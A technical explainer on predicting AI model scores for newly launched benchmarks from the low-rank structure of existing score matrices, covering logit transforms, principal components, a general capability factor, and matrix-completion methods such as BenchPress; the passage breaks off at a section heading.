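# Predicting scores on new AI benchmarks from the shared structure of existing results

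## The problem of forecasting a test that has no past

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring an AI model's answers, usually by the percentage that are correct. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult science questions. Other benchmarks use mathematical problems, software bugs to fix, or web searches that take many steps. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and anyone who wants to predict what AI systems will be able to do next year can forecast their scores.

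Forecasters usually try to predict the frontier score, which is the best score any model has reached on a benchmark by a given date. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI launched MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model has to rebuild real programs from scratch, working alone for weeks at a time. About two weeks later the frontier score was 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The forecasting problem is to predict what that score will be in a year.

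Forecasters predict scores on an older benchmark by plotting each record score against its date, fitting a line or an S-shaped curve, and extending it. A new benchmark has no past records to plot. Its makers often publish launch scores for a few existing models, which a forecaster could plot by the models' release dates. But that gives only a handful of points, and the models may be about the same age or all score close to zero. Waiting for more points doesn't help much, because most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Once a benchmark saturates, the best models are so close to full marks that the score no longer separates them, so much of what the forecaster wanted to know has already happened by the time a trend is clear.

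### Borrowing the history of other tests

A new benchmark has no past scores, but the models that people run on it have scores on older benchmarks. All known results can be arranged in a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Most of its cells are usually empty, since hardly anyone runs every model on every benchmark. The filled cells are also less reliable than they look, because a model's score depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into tools, prompts and computing time to get its best result. Epoch AI enters the highest score a model reached under any setting. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) instead keeps one standard setting per model, and reports that a change in the testing software alone can shift a score by more than five points.

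In a matrix of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, the columns tend to rise and fall together. In an example from *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026), models that score well on college chemistry questions usually score well on high-school ones too. When this holds across all the columns, the matrix is low-rank, which means that a few numbers per row and a few per column closely reproduce its entries. For the matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos use, two numbers per model and two per benchmark would come to 434, compared with 11,172 cells.

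Principal component analysis is the standard way to find such numbers in a table without gaps. With two components it approximates the score $x_{mb}$ of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$x_{mb} \approx \mu_b + f_{m1}\,\ell_{b1} + f_{m2}\,\ell_{b2}$$

Here $\mu_b$ is the average score on the benchmark. The model's capability factors, $f_{m1}$ and $f_{m2}$, are estimated from its scores on many benchmarks and help to predict its other scores. The benchmark's loadings, $\ell_{b1}$ and $\ell_{b2}$, measure how strongly its scores respond to each factor. The method first picks the single product of factor and loading that leaves the smallest sum of squared gaps between the two sides, then picks a second product to do the same with what remains. If the first factor amounts to general ability, strong and weak models score far apart on a benchmark with a high loading on it and about the same on one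 with a loading of zero.

A straight-line formula can predict scores below 0% or above 100%. Statisticians therefore often convert a score $p$, written as a fraction, into its logit, $\log(p/(1-p))$, which has no upper or lower limit. A score of 20% has a logit of −1.39, 50% has 0 and 99% has 4.60. Going from 98% to 99% raises the logit about as much as going from 50% to 67%, which fits the intuition that the last few points are hard to gain.

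Suppose that older benchmarks give three models capability factors of −1, 0 and 1. The makers of a new test run only the two weaker models, which score 20% and 40%. A straight line through the raw scores puts the third model at 60%. Converting the scores to logits first gives −1.39 and −0.41, a step of 0.98, so the third model should have a logit of 0.58, which converts back to 64%. The four-point difference hardly matters here, but for a future model with a factor of 4, the raw-score line predicts an impossible 120%, while the logit line predicts 97%.

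The same example shows how sensitive the forecast is to a single launch result. The logit line would put the third model at 72% if the weakest model had scored 15% instead of 20%, and at 57% if it had scored 25%. A change of testing software can shift a score by five points, which here would move the forecast by seven or eight.

### Description only, launch results, a year of results

How much a forecaster can learn from other benchmarks depends on how many scores the new benchmark's column already contains. At first the column is empty, and the forecaster has only a description of the benchmark and perhaps some sample tasks. Designers of recommender systems call the same problem a cold start when a film has few or no ratings. *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (Candès and Recht, 2008) shows why an empty column can't be recovered, using the simplest low-rank matrix, $M_{ij}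 = x_i y_j$, in which each entry is the product of one value for its row and one for its column. If nobody has observed an entry in column $j$, then no observation involves $y_j$, and any value of it fits the data equally well. So no method can determine the missing entries from the scores alone, however many other columns are full.

Information about an untested benchmark must come from outside the matrix, and the obvious source is the benchmark's description. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) gave language models anonymised descriptions of tests and asked what score GPT-4 or GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models, had obtained. For results reported in 2025, the predictions of OpenAI's later model GPT-5 were off by 14.8 points on average, compared with 23.0 for always guessing the overall average. Descriptions therefore help with prediction, but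 an error of 15 points still leaves considerable uncertainty.

Launch results for a handful of models make a forecast possible, but only barely. With one capability factor, a new benchmark has two unknowns, its general level and its loading. Two scores determine both but leave no data to check the fit, as in the example above. A second factor adds a third unknown. Most published tests of score prediction start with more data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos drop every benchmark with fewer than eight scores, so a test launched with results for five models would not enter their matrix. Some launch results are also more informative than others. Epoch AI points out that near 0% or 100%, a wide range of abilities corresponds to nearly the same score, so five models at 1% may reveal less than two models at 20% and 40%.

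After a year of results, the benchmark has its own trend, which forecasters can extrapolate in the ordinary way. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* tentatively cites ignoring that trend as one reason respondents underestimated progress by 20 points on Cybench, a cybersecurity test they expected to be hard.

### Filling a gap and predicting a record

Score prediction can mean two quite different tasks. One is filling in a missing score for an existing model. Matrix completion does this by assuming that the matrix of scores is low-rank and estimating its empty cells from the filled ones. The other is predicting the best score of models that nobody has built yet.

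A forecaster can estimate an existing model's capability factor from its scores on other benchmarks, but a future model has no scores. Its row in the matrix is as empty as the column of an untested benchmark, and by the argument of Candès and Recht the matrix alone cannot supply its factor either. The forecaster has to project the factor forward in time and then convert it into a score on the benchmark. The result can be called a factor forecast, and each step adds error. In the constructed example, suppose the curve is exactly right but the next model's factor is 0.7 or 1.3 instead of the projected 1. Its score will then be about 57% or 70% instead of 64%.

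A frontier score is also a maximum, the highest score any model has recorded on the benchmark, so an estimate of what a typical new model will score is likely to be lower. The frontier score depends on how many developers release strong models, whether anyone runs those models on the benchmark, and how hard testers work to elicit their best performance. It never falls unless someone corrects an earlier result.

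Most published work fills gaps in existing results. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) divides earlier research into methods that fill in cells of the score matrix and methods that estimate a model's full score from its answers to a small sample of the questions. Both kinds of method predict scores for models that already exist. Zeng and Papailiopoulos come closer to forecasting when they predict the scores of 27 models using only models released earlier, but they first reveal between one and ten scores of each new model, and their target benchmarks are established ones. Success at this task can reduce the amount of testing needed, but it doesn't establish whether a forecaster can predict next year's highest score on a newly released test.

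### Counting the misses

The choice of error measure can change which forecasting method ranks best. The median absolute error, in score points, is the middle value when the misses are sorted by size, ignoring their direction. The root-mean-square error squares the misses, averages the squares and takes the root, so large misses dominate it. Five forecasts that miss by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 26 points have a median absolute error of 4 and a root-mean-square error of about 12. Zeng and Papailiopoulos prefer medians because a few large misses would otherwise obscure the typical case. That is reasonable for someone filling in thousands of cells, but someone forecasting scores on a single new benchmark has more reason to worry about a 26-point miss.

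R squared compares the errors with the spread of the scores:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared errors}}{\text{sum of squared distances from the mean}}$$

An R squared of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means no better than predicting the mean every time, and a negative value means worse than that. The same prediction error gives a higher R squared when the tested models' scores vary more. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a root-mean-square error of about 6.3 points gives an R squared of 0.9. For a group of leading models whose scores have a standard deviation of only 4 points, the same error gives an R squared of about −1.5.

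These numbers mean little without a simple baseline, a prediction that anyone could make without the method. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report a median absolute error of 4.63 points on their own matrix, against 10.04 for predicting each benchmark's average, a reduction of 54%. On a second matrix, built from the public leaderboard HELM, their error is only 2.87 points, but predicting each benchmark's median score already gives an error of 4.12, so the reduction is only about 30%. A method for forecasting a later frontier score adds something only if it beats two simple baselines, one predicting that the record will stay where it was at launch and the other that it will rise as much as records on earlier benchmarks did over the same period.

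### Two approaches and a doubt

On one view, the shared structure of existing results is enough to forecast scores on a new benchmark. The forecaster uses years of scores to place every model on a common scale, uses a few launch results to place the new benchmark on the same scale, and extrapolates from there. Ho and colleagues suggest using their own capability scale this way, especially for benchmarks with few results, but warn that the forecaster must check whether a single number captures what the benchmark measures.

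The rival view is that predicting scores on a new test requires examining the test itself. A difficulty judgement is a prediction that a person or a language model makes from a test's questions and how hard they look. It is the only option when no model has a score on the test yet, and its defenders can argue that it is still necessary when the launch results are all near zero. Ho and colleagues concede that their method is weak here. Most scores on the newest benchmarks lie on the flat part of the curve, so they think the method probably overestimates how hard those benchmarks are.

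Sceptics doubt that either approach can predict the scores of frontier models. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks and found that prediction "fails just when it is most needed: at the evaluation frontier". When the new models were better than those used to fit the methods, most methods did no better than taking the average score on a random sample of questions. The study estimated full scores from up to 50 answers, so it does not test factor forecasts directly. Its results are still discouraging, because the methods could use some of the new model's own answers, which are unavailable when forecasting a model that has not been built.

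Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, raises a different doubt, that the measure being forecast may change. Costa treats a dated forecast as a claim about one version of a measuring system, including its testing protocol and its method of linking old results to new ones. FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% across the first three of its four tiers, and Epoch AI now rescales scores from the original version. An accurate forecast of the original scores would have had to account for mistakes in the answer key as well as the models' progress.

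## The evidence that a few numbers determine most scores

The statistical approach depends on the empirical claim that a few numbers per model can reproduce most of its scores. Researchers usually test this claim by measuring how much of the variation in a score matrix the first few principal components explain. They typically rescale each benchmark's scores to a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores don't dominate. The total variance across $K$ benchmarks is then $K$, so a first component with variance $\lambda_1$ explains a share $\lambda_1/K$ of it.

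That share depends on how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If $\bar r$ is the average correlation over all pairs, then

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{K} \;\ge\; \frac{1+(K-1)\,\bar r}{K}$$

Adding up a model's $K$ rescaled scores and dividing by $\sqrt{K}$ gives a crude overall score with variance $1+(K-1)\bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the average correlation between benchmarks. The first principal component has the largest variance of any weighted sum whose squared weights add up to 1, so its variance is at least this large. The total variance is $K$, so an average correlation of 0.73 over 12 benchmarks means the first component has a share of at least 75%. Over four benchmarks, the same correlation gives a minimum of about 80%, and even four unrelated benchmarks give the first component 25%. A percentage from a small set of benchmarks will therefore look better than one from a large set with the same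 average correlation.

### From three factors to one

Psychologists developed these methods to study people's test scores. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that scores on different mental tests tend to correlate, and proposed that a single general ability explains the correlation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component of a set of human tests typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in scores.

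*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied factor analysis to 29 models and 27 tasks from HELM. Factor analysis resembles principal component analysis, but it tries to explain only the part of each score that is shared with other tests and sets aside the rest, which includes measurement error. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Using a criterion that weighs fit against simplicity, the researchers chose three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The factors explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, or 82% in total (the individual figures are rounded). The fit was poor, as the researchers expected with so few models, but a Bayesian version of the analysis, which copes better with small samples, found similar groups of tasks.

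Finding three factors is compatible with a dominant general ability, because Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors, a standard step that makes factors easier to interpret by redistributing the explained variance among them. The average correlation across the 27 tasks was 0.56, so by the inequality above, an unrotated first component would have explained at least about 58% of the variance. The language-modelling factor also rested largely on tasks that measure how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and later studies mostly left those tasks out. Instruction-tuned models, which have extra training in following requests, tended to do better on the reasoning factor and worse on the language-modelling one.

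*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analyzed many more models, 1,232 from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of mostly small, downloadable models. A single factor explained 85% of the variance in their scores, and a second raised the total only to 87%. To check whether the result depended on particular tests, Ilić repeatedly drew two separate sets of ten tests and computed a general factor from each. The two factors correlated at 0.99 on average. That stability is impressive, but the tests were very similar to begin with, since 19 of the 22 in the main analysis were subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

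In a follow-up with more varied tests, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models and 12 tests and attributed a smaller share of the variance, 65.6%, to the general factor. (Zeng and Papailiopoulos mistakenly attach the earlier 85% to this study.) Correlations between pairs of tests averaged 0.73 and ranged from 0.35 to 0.99. A general factor plus a weaker one for knowledge and reading fit the data better than either a single factor or the four separate abilities that the researchers had expected beneath the general one, neither of which fit well. Part of the drop from 85% comes from the change of method, because the weaker factor takes some of the shared variance. The first principal component of the same scores would have explained at least 75%.

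Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed the scores of 77 base models, which have had no instruction tuning, on eight benchmarks. Less than 1% of the scores were missing. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all eight benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. Within each family of models, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used for training, with an R squared above 0.9. Because the component follows something that developers control, it isn't just an artefact of the table.

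The variance behind this finding may reflect differences in model size. Model families contain small and large versions, and the large version scores higher on nearly any test. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such analyses is largely a proxy for size. This seems too strong for the 591 models of Ilić and Gignac, where the general factor's correlation with the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) was only 0.54, or 0.62 by rank. Still, a table that mixes very small and very large models will produce a large first component whether or not models of equal size share any ability. Ruan and colleagues also warn that the result depends heavily on which models and benchmarks are chosen.

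### Frontier models and newer tests

A general factor also appears among the leading models and difficult benchmarks that matter more to a forecaster. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one across ten benchmarks and 156 models. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

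Some of the individual correlations are very uncertain, since Epoch AI required only five models in common for each pair of benchmarks. Two unrelated rankings of five models reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Chance could explain many individual correlations, though it can't easily explain a median of 0.73 over more than a hundred pairs.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to benchmarks created since 2023. The first component explained about half the variance, and its largest weights were all positive. It was also much larger than the components found in random data of the same shape. By the same comparison, the second component was borderline and the rest looked like noise.

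The second component gave positive weights to benchmarks where a model acts as an agent, such as by operating a computer or doing office tasks, and negative weights to video, visual physics and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. When Epoch AI sorted models by it, the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the bottom five were all OpenAI models, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI thinks this reflects Anthropic's priorities, since the company focused on agentic coding and its models weren't exceptional at advanced mathematics. Because the component is borderline, it is weak evidence for any particular interpretation, though such a recognisable pattern is unlikely to be pure noise.

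Zeng and Papailiopoulos instead hid known scores in their matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, then predicted them using matrix completion with different numbers of factors. The error was lowest with two factors for both raw scores and logits. Two factors also worked best for logits when they removed a group of newer models from the training data and predicted those models' hidden scores. This test is more useful to a forecaster than a percentage of variance because it measures prediction directly.

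Zeng and Papailiopoulos's first factor is again general, and all 133 benchmarks have loadings of the same sign on it. Their method had filled in most of the matrix behind this factor, so they also checked it against the reported scores alone, and 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with it. The second factor separates coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web search. Four of the five models at the coding end are Claude models. Epoch AI's component also has Claude models at one end and difficult mathematics at the other, but it places agentic tasks on the Claude side, whereas Zeng and Papailiopoulos find agentic web search on the mathematics side.

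Smola shows how much the number of components can vary between datasets when the method stays the same. Two components explain 90% of the variance for 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. Reaching 90% takes six components for 263 text-embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search and similar uses, on 56 tasks, and eight for 118 models on 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards. Eight is still small compared with 114, so the matrix is usefully low-rank, but a forecaster can't fit eight loadings for a new benchmark with five launch results.

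### Why the counts disagree

The simplest reason is that the studies cover different models and tests. A component can only describe differences between the models in the table. The ADeLe Team, a research group that rates test questions by the abilities they demand, points out that an ability that all the models have, or that all of them lack, explains no variance and never appears as a factor. Different generations of models can therefore have different factors, even if every analysis is correct. The choice of tests matters just as much. Nineteen subjects from one exam will produce a very strong first component, and adding a few video or computer-use benchmarks will weaken it.

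Empty cells cause another kind of disagreement, because principal component analysis needs a complete table and its result depends on how the empty cells are filled. Suppose all pairs of 133 benchmarks have a true correlation of 0.73, and each empty cell is filled with its benchmark's average. If a fraction $p$ of the cells is observed at random, each correlation shrinks to about $p$ times its true value. With 23.3% of the cells observed, 0.73 becomes 0.17, and the first component's share of the variance falls from 73% to about 18%. Filling the cells by matrix completion with two factors instead raises the share of the leading components, because the filled cells follow two factors exactly.

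None of the recent studies makes exactly this mistake. Epoch AI fills each gap with a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar models. Smola estimates the correlations in sparse tables with a statistical procedure that assumes scores are missing at random. Smola concedes that this assumption is probably false, since a model's age, provider and popularity affect which benchmarks people run on it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos measure variance only on parts of the matrix that have no gaps. These methods are all reasonable, but they can give different answers for the same scores.

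The choice between raw scores and logits can also change how many components an analysis finds. Suppose three models have capability factors of −3, 0 and 3, an easy benchmark's logit is the factor plus 2, and a hard one's is the factor minus 2. The easy scores are 27%, 88% and 99%, and the hard scores are 1%, 12% and 73%. Between the first two models, the easy score rises 61 points and the hard score 11. Between the last two, the easy score rises 11 points and the hard score 61. A single factor with a linear effect on scores can't reproduce both changes, so an analysis of the raw scores needs two components even though one ability produced all six scores. Logits remove this problem but exaggerate noise near the ends of the scale. On a test with 100 questions, going from one correct answer to two changes the logit by 0.70, while going from 50 to 51 changes it by only 0.04.

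The criterion for counting may matter most. Adding a component always increases the variance explained, even if it only fits noise, and benchmark scores are noisy. The mathematics contest AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a model that solves about half of such problems has a sampling error of roughly nine points on a single run. Explaining 90% of the variance therefore means explaining some of this noise. Held-out error, by contrast, rises once additional factors fit noise. It also depends on how much data there is, because in a sparse table a real third or fourth factor may be impossible to estimate accurately enough to improve the predictions. Smola's eight components and the two factors of Zeng and Papailiopoulos can therefore both be right, since a matrix may contain eight dimensions of real variation of which only two are currently useful for prediction.

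### Tables with six or seven models

Zeng and Papailiopoulos support their choice of two factors with four smaller tables with no missing scores, taken from the full matrix. Two components explain more than 90% of the variance in each of these tables. The table below adds the maximum number of components each could have. After the analysis subtracts each benchmark's average, $n$ models can differ in at most $n-1$ independent ways.

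| Benchmarks | Models | Most components possible | First component | First two | First two if all were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 4 | 90.4% | 97.6% | 50% |
| 7 | 11 | 7 | 78.2% | 91.2% | 29% |
| 10 | 7 | 6 | 86.5% | 95.0% | 33% |
| 13 | 6 | 5 | 89.6% | 95.9% | 40% |

In the last row, two components out of a possible five explain 95.9% of the variance, compared with 40% under an even split, but six models are too few to show much about how 13 benchmarks relate. The first row has enough models but only four benchmarks. No row has many of both, because no such table is public for recent models. The models with complete results are also unlikely to be typical, since developers and testers run the popular benchmarks on the popular models. These tables support a strong first component, but the evidence for exactly two factors comes from the held-out test.

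Smola found a more serious weakness in a smaller version of the same data, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks. He chose five benchmarks and used them to predict a model's remaining scores from the estimated correlations. If those correlations had been accurate, the R squared would have been 0.756. On models left out of the estimation, it was −0.085, slightly worse than predicting the average. For the complete MMLU table, the corresponding values were 0.921 and 0.920. Smola concludes that too few models in the first dataset were scored on the same benchmarks to estimate its correlations well.

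This doesn't directly contradict the accurate predictions of Zeng and Papailiopoulos. In their main comparison, they reveal half of each model's known scores and report the median error. Smola's method uses only the scores a model has on the five benchmarks, and R squared is more sensitive to large misses than the median error is. But the result does suggest that, although benchmark scores are well established to rise and fall together generally, the strength of the relationship between two particular benchmarks is often uncertain, even with dozens of models in the table. A newly released benchmark has far fewer scores than the ones in this experiment.

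### Models released years apart

A model from 2025 beats one from 2020 on almost any test. If a table of scores includes models from both years, its benchmarks will correlate even if models of the same age show no common pattern. Epoch AI acknowledges that this helps explain some of its high correlations. Its data for METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Its data for Fiction.liveBench begin only in December 2024, and over such a short period two benchmarks may well rank the models differently.

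Krakauer found that the first component explained 90% of the variance among 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks. Krakauer then fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores by release date and repeated the analysis on how far each model was above or below that line. Release date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in a benchmark's scores. After Krakauer removed this trend, all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks were still positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component explained 77% of the remaining variance. So models that score above the trend on one benchmark tend to score above it on others.

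The contribution of dates to a single correlation is easy to calculate. If release date explains shares $d_1$ and $d_2$ of the variance on two benchmarks that both improve over time, and the deviations from the two trends have a correlation of $r_{\text{dev}}$, then the ordinary correlation is

$$r = \sqrt{d_1 d_2} + \sqrt{(1-d_1)(1-d_2)}\; r_{\text{dev}}$$

For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, Krakauer's figures are 47% and 72%, and the correlation between the deviations is 0.47. The first term is then 0.58 and the second is 0.18, which add up to 0.76. About three quarters of the correlation between these two benchmarks therefore comes from both improving over time. This pair had the weakest correlation after the adjustment, so the proportion is lower for the others.

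The adjusted 77% is probably still too high as a measure of shared ability among similar models. Removing a straight-line trend corrects only crudely for progress over time, and it doesn't correct for size, since developers release small and large models on the same day. The sample is also tiny. When Krakauer divided the models into periods and used four benchmarks, the first component's share was 92% for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for seven from the following months, and 64% for four from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The average correlation fell from 0.90 in the first group to 0.43 in the last. Krakauer admits that four models can't establish a trend, but one would expect a decline if a shorter time span leaves less for a general factor to explain, and possibly also if developers have begun to specialise.

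However, the tendency of scores on all benchmarks to rise together over time is part of what a forecaster wants to extrapolate, since next year's frontier models will also be newer than today's. But this shared trend is less informative than the high correlations suggest. Scores on Krakauer's five benchmarks rose by between 9 and 34 points a year, so a forecaster who knows that scores on a new benchmark will rise with the others still knows little about how fast.

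### What this gives a forecaster

The evidence for a dominant general factor supports the statistical approach. The factor has appeared with different methods and in different sets of models and tests, and it remains after adjusting for release date. Scores on almost all benchmarks so far have reflected this factor, so a forecaster can reasonably start by assuming that scores on a new one will too. The second factor is less dependable, because studies agree only loosely on what it is and it may change as developers change their priorities. After removing the general factor, Krakauer found a correlation of 0.92 between competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 0.13 among models from the next six months.

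However, all these results describe benchmarks that are already in the matrix. They don't determine how strongly a new benchmark will load on the general factor, which nobody knows on the day it is released. Existing benchmarks vary considerably. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.90 between its single capability index and the benchmarks in it, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. These are rank correlations, but treating them as ordinary ones gives a rough estimate of the forecast error. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, a correlation of 0.90 with the index leaves a typical error of about 9 points, and a correlation of 0.46 leaves about 18. Both estimates assume that the forecaster already knows the exact relationship between index and score.

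The benchmarks in these studies were also included because people had run them on enough models and the scores varied enough to be useful, which may not be true of a new benchmark. A benchmark released because current models fail at it may depend on an ability they all lack, and by the ADeLe Team's argument, no analysis of past scores could have found a factor for that ability. If such an ability exists, scores on a new benchmark could stay near zero while the general factor rises, then improve quickly for reasons that don't show up in the old scores.

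A minor second factor can affect the frontier score in particular. If the leading developers are about equal in general capability but specialise in different things, the developer whose models best suit a benchmark will usually hold the record on it. A forecast based only on the general factor will then tend to be too low, by an amount that depends on how much specialisation raises scores on that benchmark.

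Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe the two factors as a property of their May 2026 data, and leave open whether a third will emerge as new models arrive. Benchmarks are being added faster than models are being tested on them. Their August update covers 129 models and 253 benchmarks, but only 15% of the model-benchmark pairs have scores, down from 23.3%.

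## Filling in a partly empty column: matrix completion

If a few numbers per model and per benchmark reproduce most known scores, matrix completion can use them to predict the missing ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a matrix completion method, BenchPress, for their score matrix. They compared 84 combinations of seven score transforms and twelve prediction methods, and chose one that was close to the best in accuracy and could fill every cell.

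### BenchPress step by step

BenchPress first converts percentage scores to logits, moving scores of exactly 0% or 100% slightly inwards because their logits would be infinite. Ratings without a fixed range, such as the Codeforces rating for competitive programming, are not converted. In validation tests, the median error was 5.20 points with logits and 5.95 with raw scores.

BenchPress then standardises each column by subtracting the benchmark's average logit $\mu_b$ from each known value and dividing by the benchmark's standard deviation $\sigma_b$. A standardised value of 1 means one standard deviation above the benchmark's average, whether the benchmark is easy or hard.

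In these units, the prediction for model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \bar{x} + (\bar{x}_{m} - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x}_{b} - \bar{x}) + u_m \cdot v_b$$

Here $\bar{x}$, the global level, is the average of all known values. The first bracket is the model offset, which is how far the model's average is above or below the global level. The second bracket is the same offset for the benchmark. The last term, $u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}$, is the rank-2 correction, which multiplies each of the model's two capability factors by the benchmark's corresponding loading and adds the products.

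Standardising gives every column an average of zero, so the global level and the benchmark offset are both zero, and the prediction is the model offset plus the correction. The benchmark's difficulty is stored in $\mu_b$ and added back at the end. The model offset captures much of a model's general ability, and the correction describes where the model does better or worse than its own average. The offsets matter a lot in such a sparse matrix. A similar factorisation without them had a median error of 8.16 points, compared with 4.63 for BenchPress.

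To find the factors and loadings, BenchPress minimises

$$\sum_{(m,b)\in\Omega} \left(r_{mb} - u_m \cdot v_b\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\sum_m \lVert u_m\rVert^2 + \sum_b \lVert v_b\rVert^2\right)$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of filled cells and $r_{mb}$ is the part of a known value that the offsets leave unexplained. The first sum measures how badly the correction fits the known scores. The second is a ridge penalty, with $\lambda = 0.1$, which keeps factors and loadings small unless the scores give a good reason for large ones. Without it, a model with three or four scores could get extreme factors that fit those scores perfectly and predict the rest badly.

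No formula gives all the factors and loadings at once, because they multiply each other. But if the factors are fixed, the best loadings for each benchmark have an exact solution:

$$v_b = \Big(\sum_{m} u_m u_m^{\top} + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \sum_{m} u_m\, r_{mb}$$

Both sums run over the models with a known score on benchmark $b$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The same formula, with factors and loadings swapped, gives each model's factors when the loadings are fixed. Alternating least squares repeats the two calculations in turn. Neither can make the fit worse, so the values converge. Different random starting values can lead to different solutions, so BenchPress averages ten runs.

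The last step reverses the first two. BenchPress multiplies the prediction by $\sigma_b$, adds $\mu_b$ and converts the logit back to a percentage. Suppose a benchmark has an average logit of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and a model has an offset of 0.8 and a correction of −0.2. The standardised prediction is 0.6, which gives a logit of 0.9 and a score of 71%.

### Correlations and a pretrained network

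Smola predicts missing scores directly from the correlations between benchmarks, without any factors. Let $A$ be the benchmarks on which a new model has scores, $z_A$ those scores in standardised form, and $T$ the benchmarks to predict. The prediction is

$$\hat{z}_T = R_{TA}\,(R_{AA} + \lambda I)^{-1} z_A$$

where $R_{TA}$ contains the correlations between the benchmarks in $T$ and those in $A$, $R_{AA}$ contains the correlations within $A$, and $\lambda$ is 0.01. This is the conditional mean of a Gaussian distribution, meaning the average of the unknown scores given the known ones, apart from the small ridge term. The scores don't have to be Gaussian for it to be useful. Without the ridge term and with the true correlations, it has the smallest expected squared error of any linear predictor, whatever the distribution. The inverse matrix stops two nearly identical tests from counting twice.

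Smola's formula differs from BenchPress most clearly when a model has only one known score. Suppose that score is one standard deviation above average, on a benchmark that has a correlation of 0.8 with the one to be predicted. Smola's formula predicts 0.79 standard deviations above average, because an imperfect correlation pulls the prediction towards the average. In BenchPress, the model offset is 1, which leaves no residual for the correction to fit, so the penalty sets the model's factors to zero. BenchPress therefore predicts one standard deviation above average on every benchmark.

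Smola's predictor works well when most cells are full. Using five benchmarks chosen for their correlations with the others, it reached an R squared of 0.92 on the MMLU subjects, 0.77 on text-embedding tasks and 0.61 on results pooled from nine leaderboards. On the early, smaller version of the BenchPress data, where the estimated correlations were unreliable, no way of choosing the five helped much, and a random choice did best, with an R squared of 0.12. Smola also tried low-rank matrix completion in place of his own formula and found no significant improvement.

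A more ambitious approach is to train a neural network to complete matrices in general. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) presents MatrixFormer, a 78-million-parameter network trained on more than a million artificial matrices with some entries hidden. Most of these matrices were built from a limited number of underlying factors. The network treats each cell as a separate input, and its eight layers combine information first along rows and then along columns. It produces a probability distribution for each empty cell and uses the mean as its prediction. It needs no further training on benchmark scores.

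Saha and colleagues compared MatrixFormer with Smola's formula on his four main datasets. They held out a tenth of the models at a time, revealed each held-out model's scores on up to 15 selected benchmarks and predicted its other scores. The table gives the root-mean-square errors when 15 benchmarks were revealed, in units of the standard deviation of each benchmark's scores.

| Score matrix | Cells filled | MatrixFormer | Smola's formula |
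|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 100% | 0.290 | 0.271 |
| Text-embedding tasks | 77% | 0.405 | 0.401 |
| Nine pooled leaderboards | 31% | 0.608 | 0.717 |
| Early BenchPress data | 34% | 0.907 | 1.179 |

MatrixFormer helps most where the matrix is sparse, which is encouraging for benchmark forecasting. On the early BenchPress data, Smola's formula did about as well as predicting each benchmark's average, and MatrixFormer clearly beat the formula. But its error of 0.907 standard deviations is still large, about 18 points on a benchmark whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Saha and colleagues didn't compare MatrixFormer with BenchPress's own algorithm.

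### What BenchPress's accuracy figures measure

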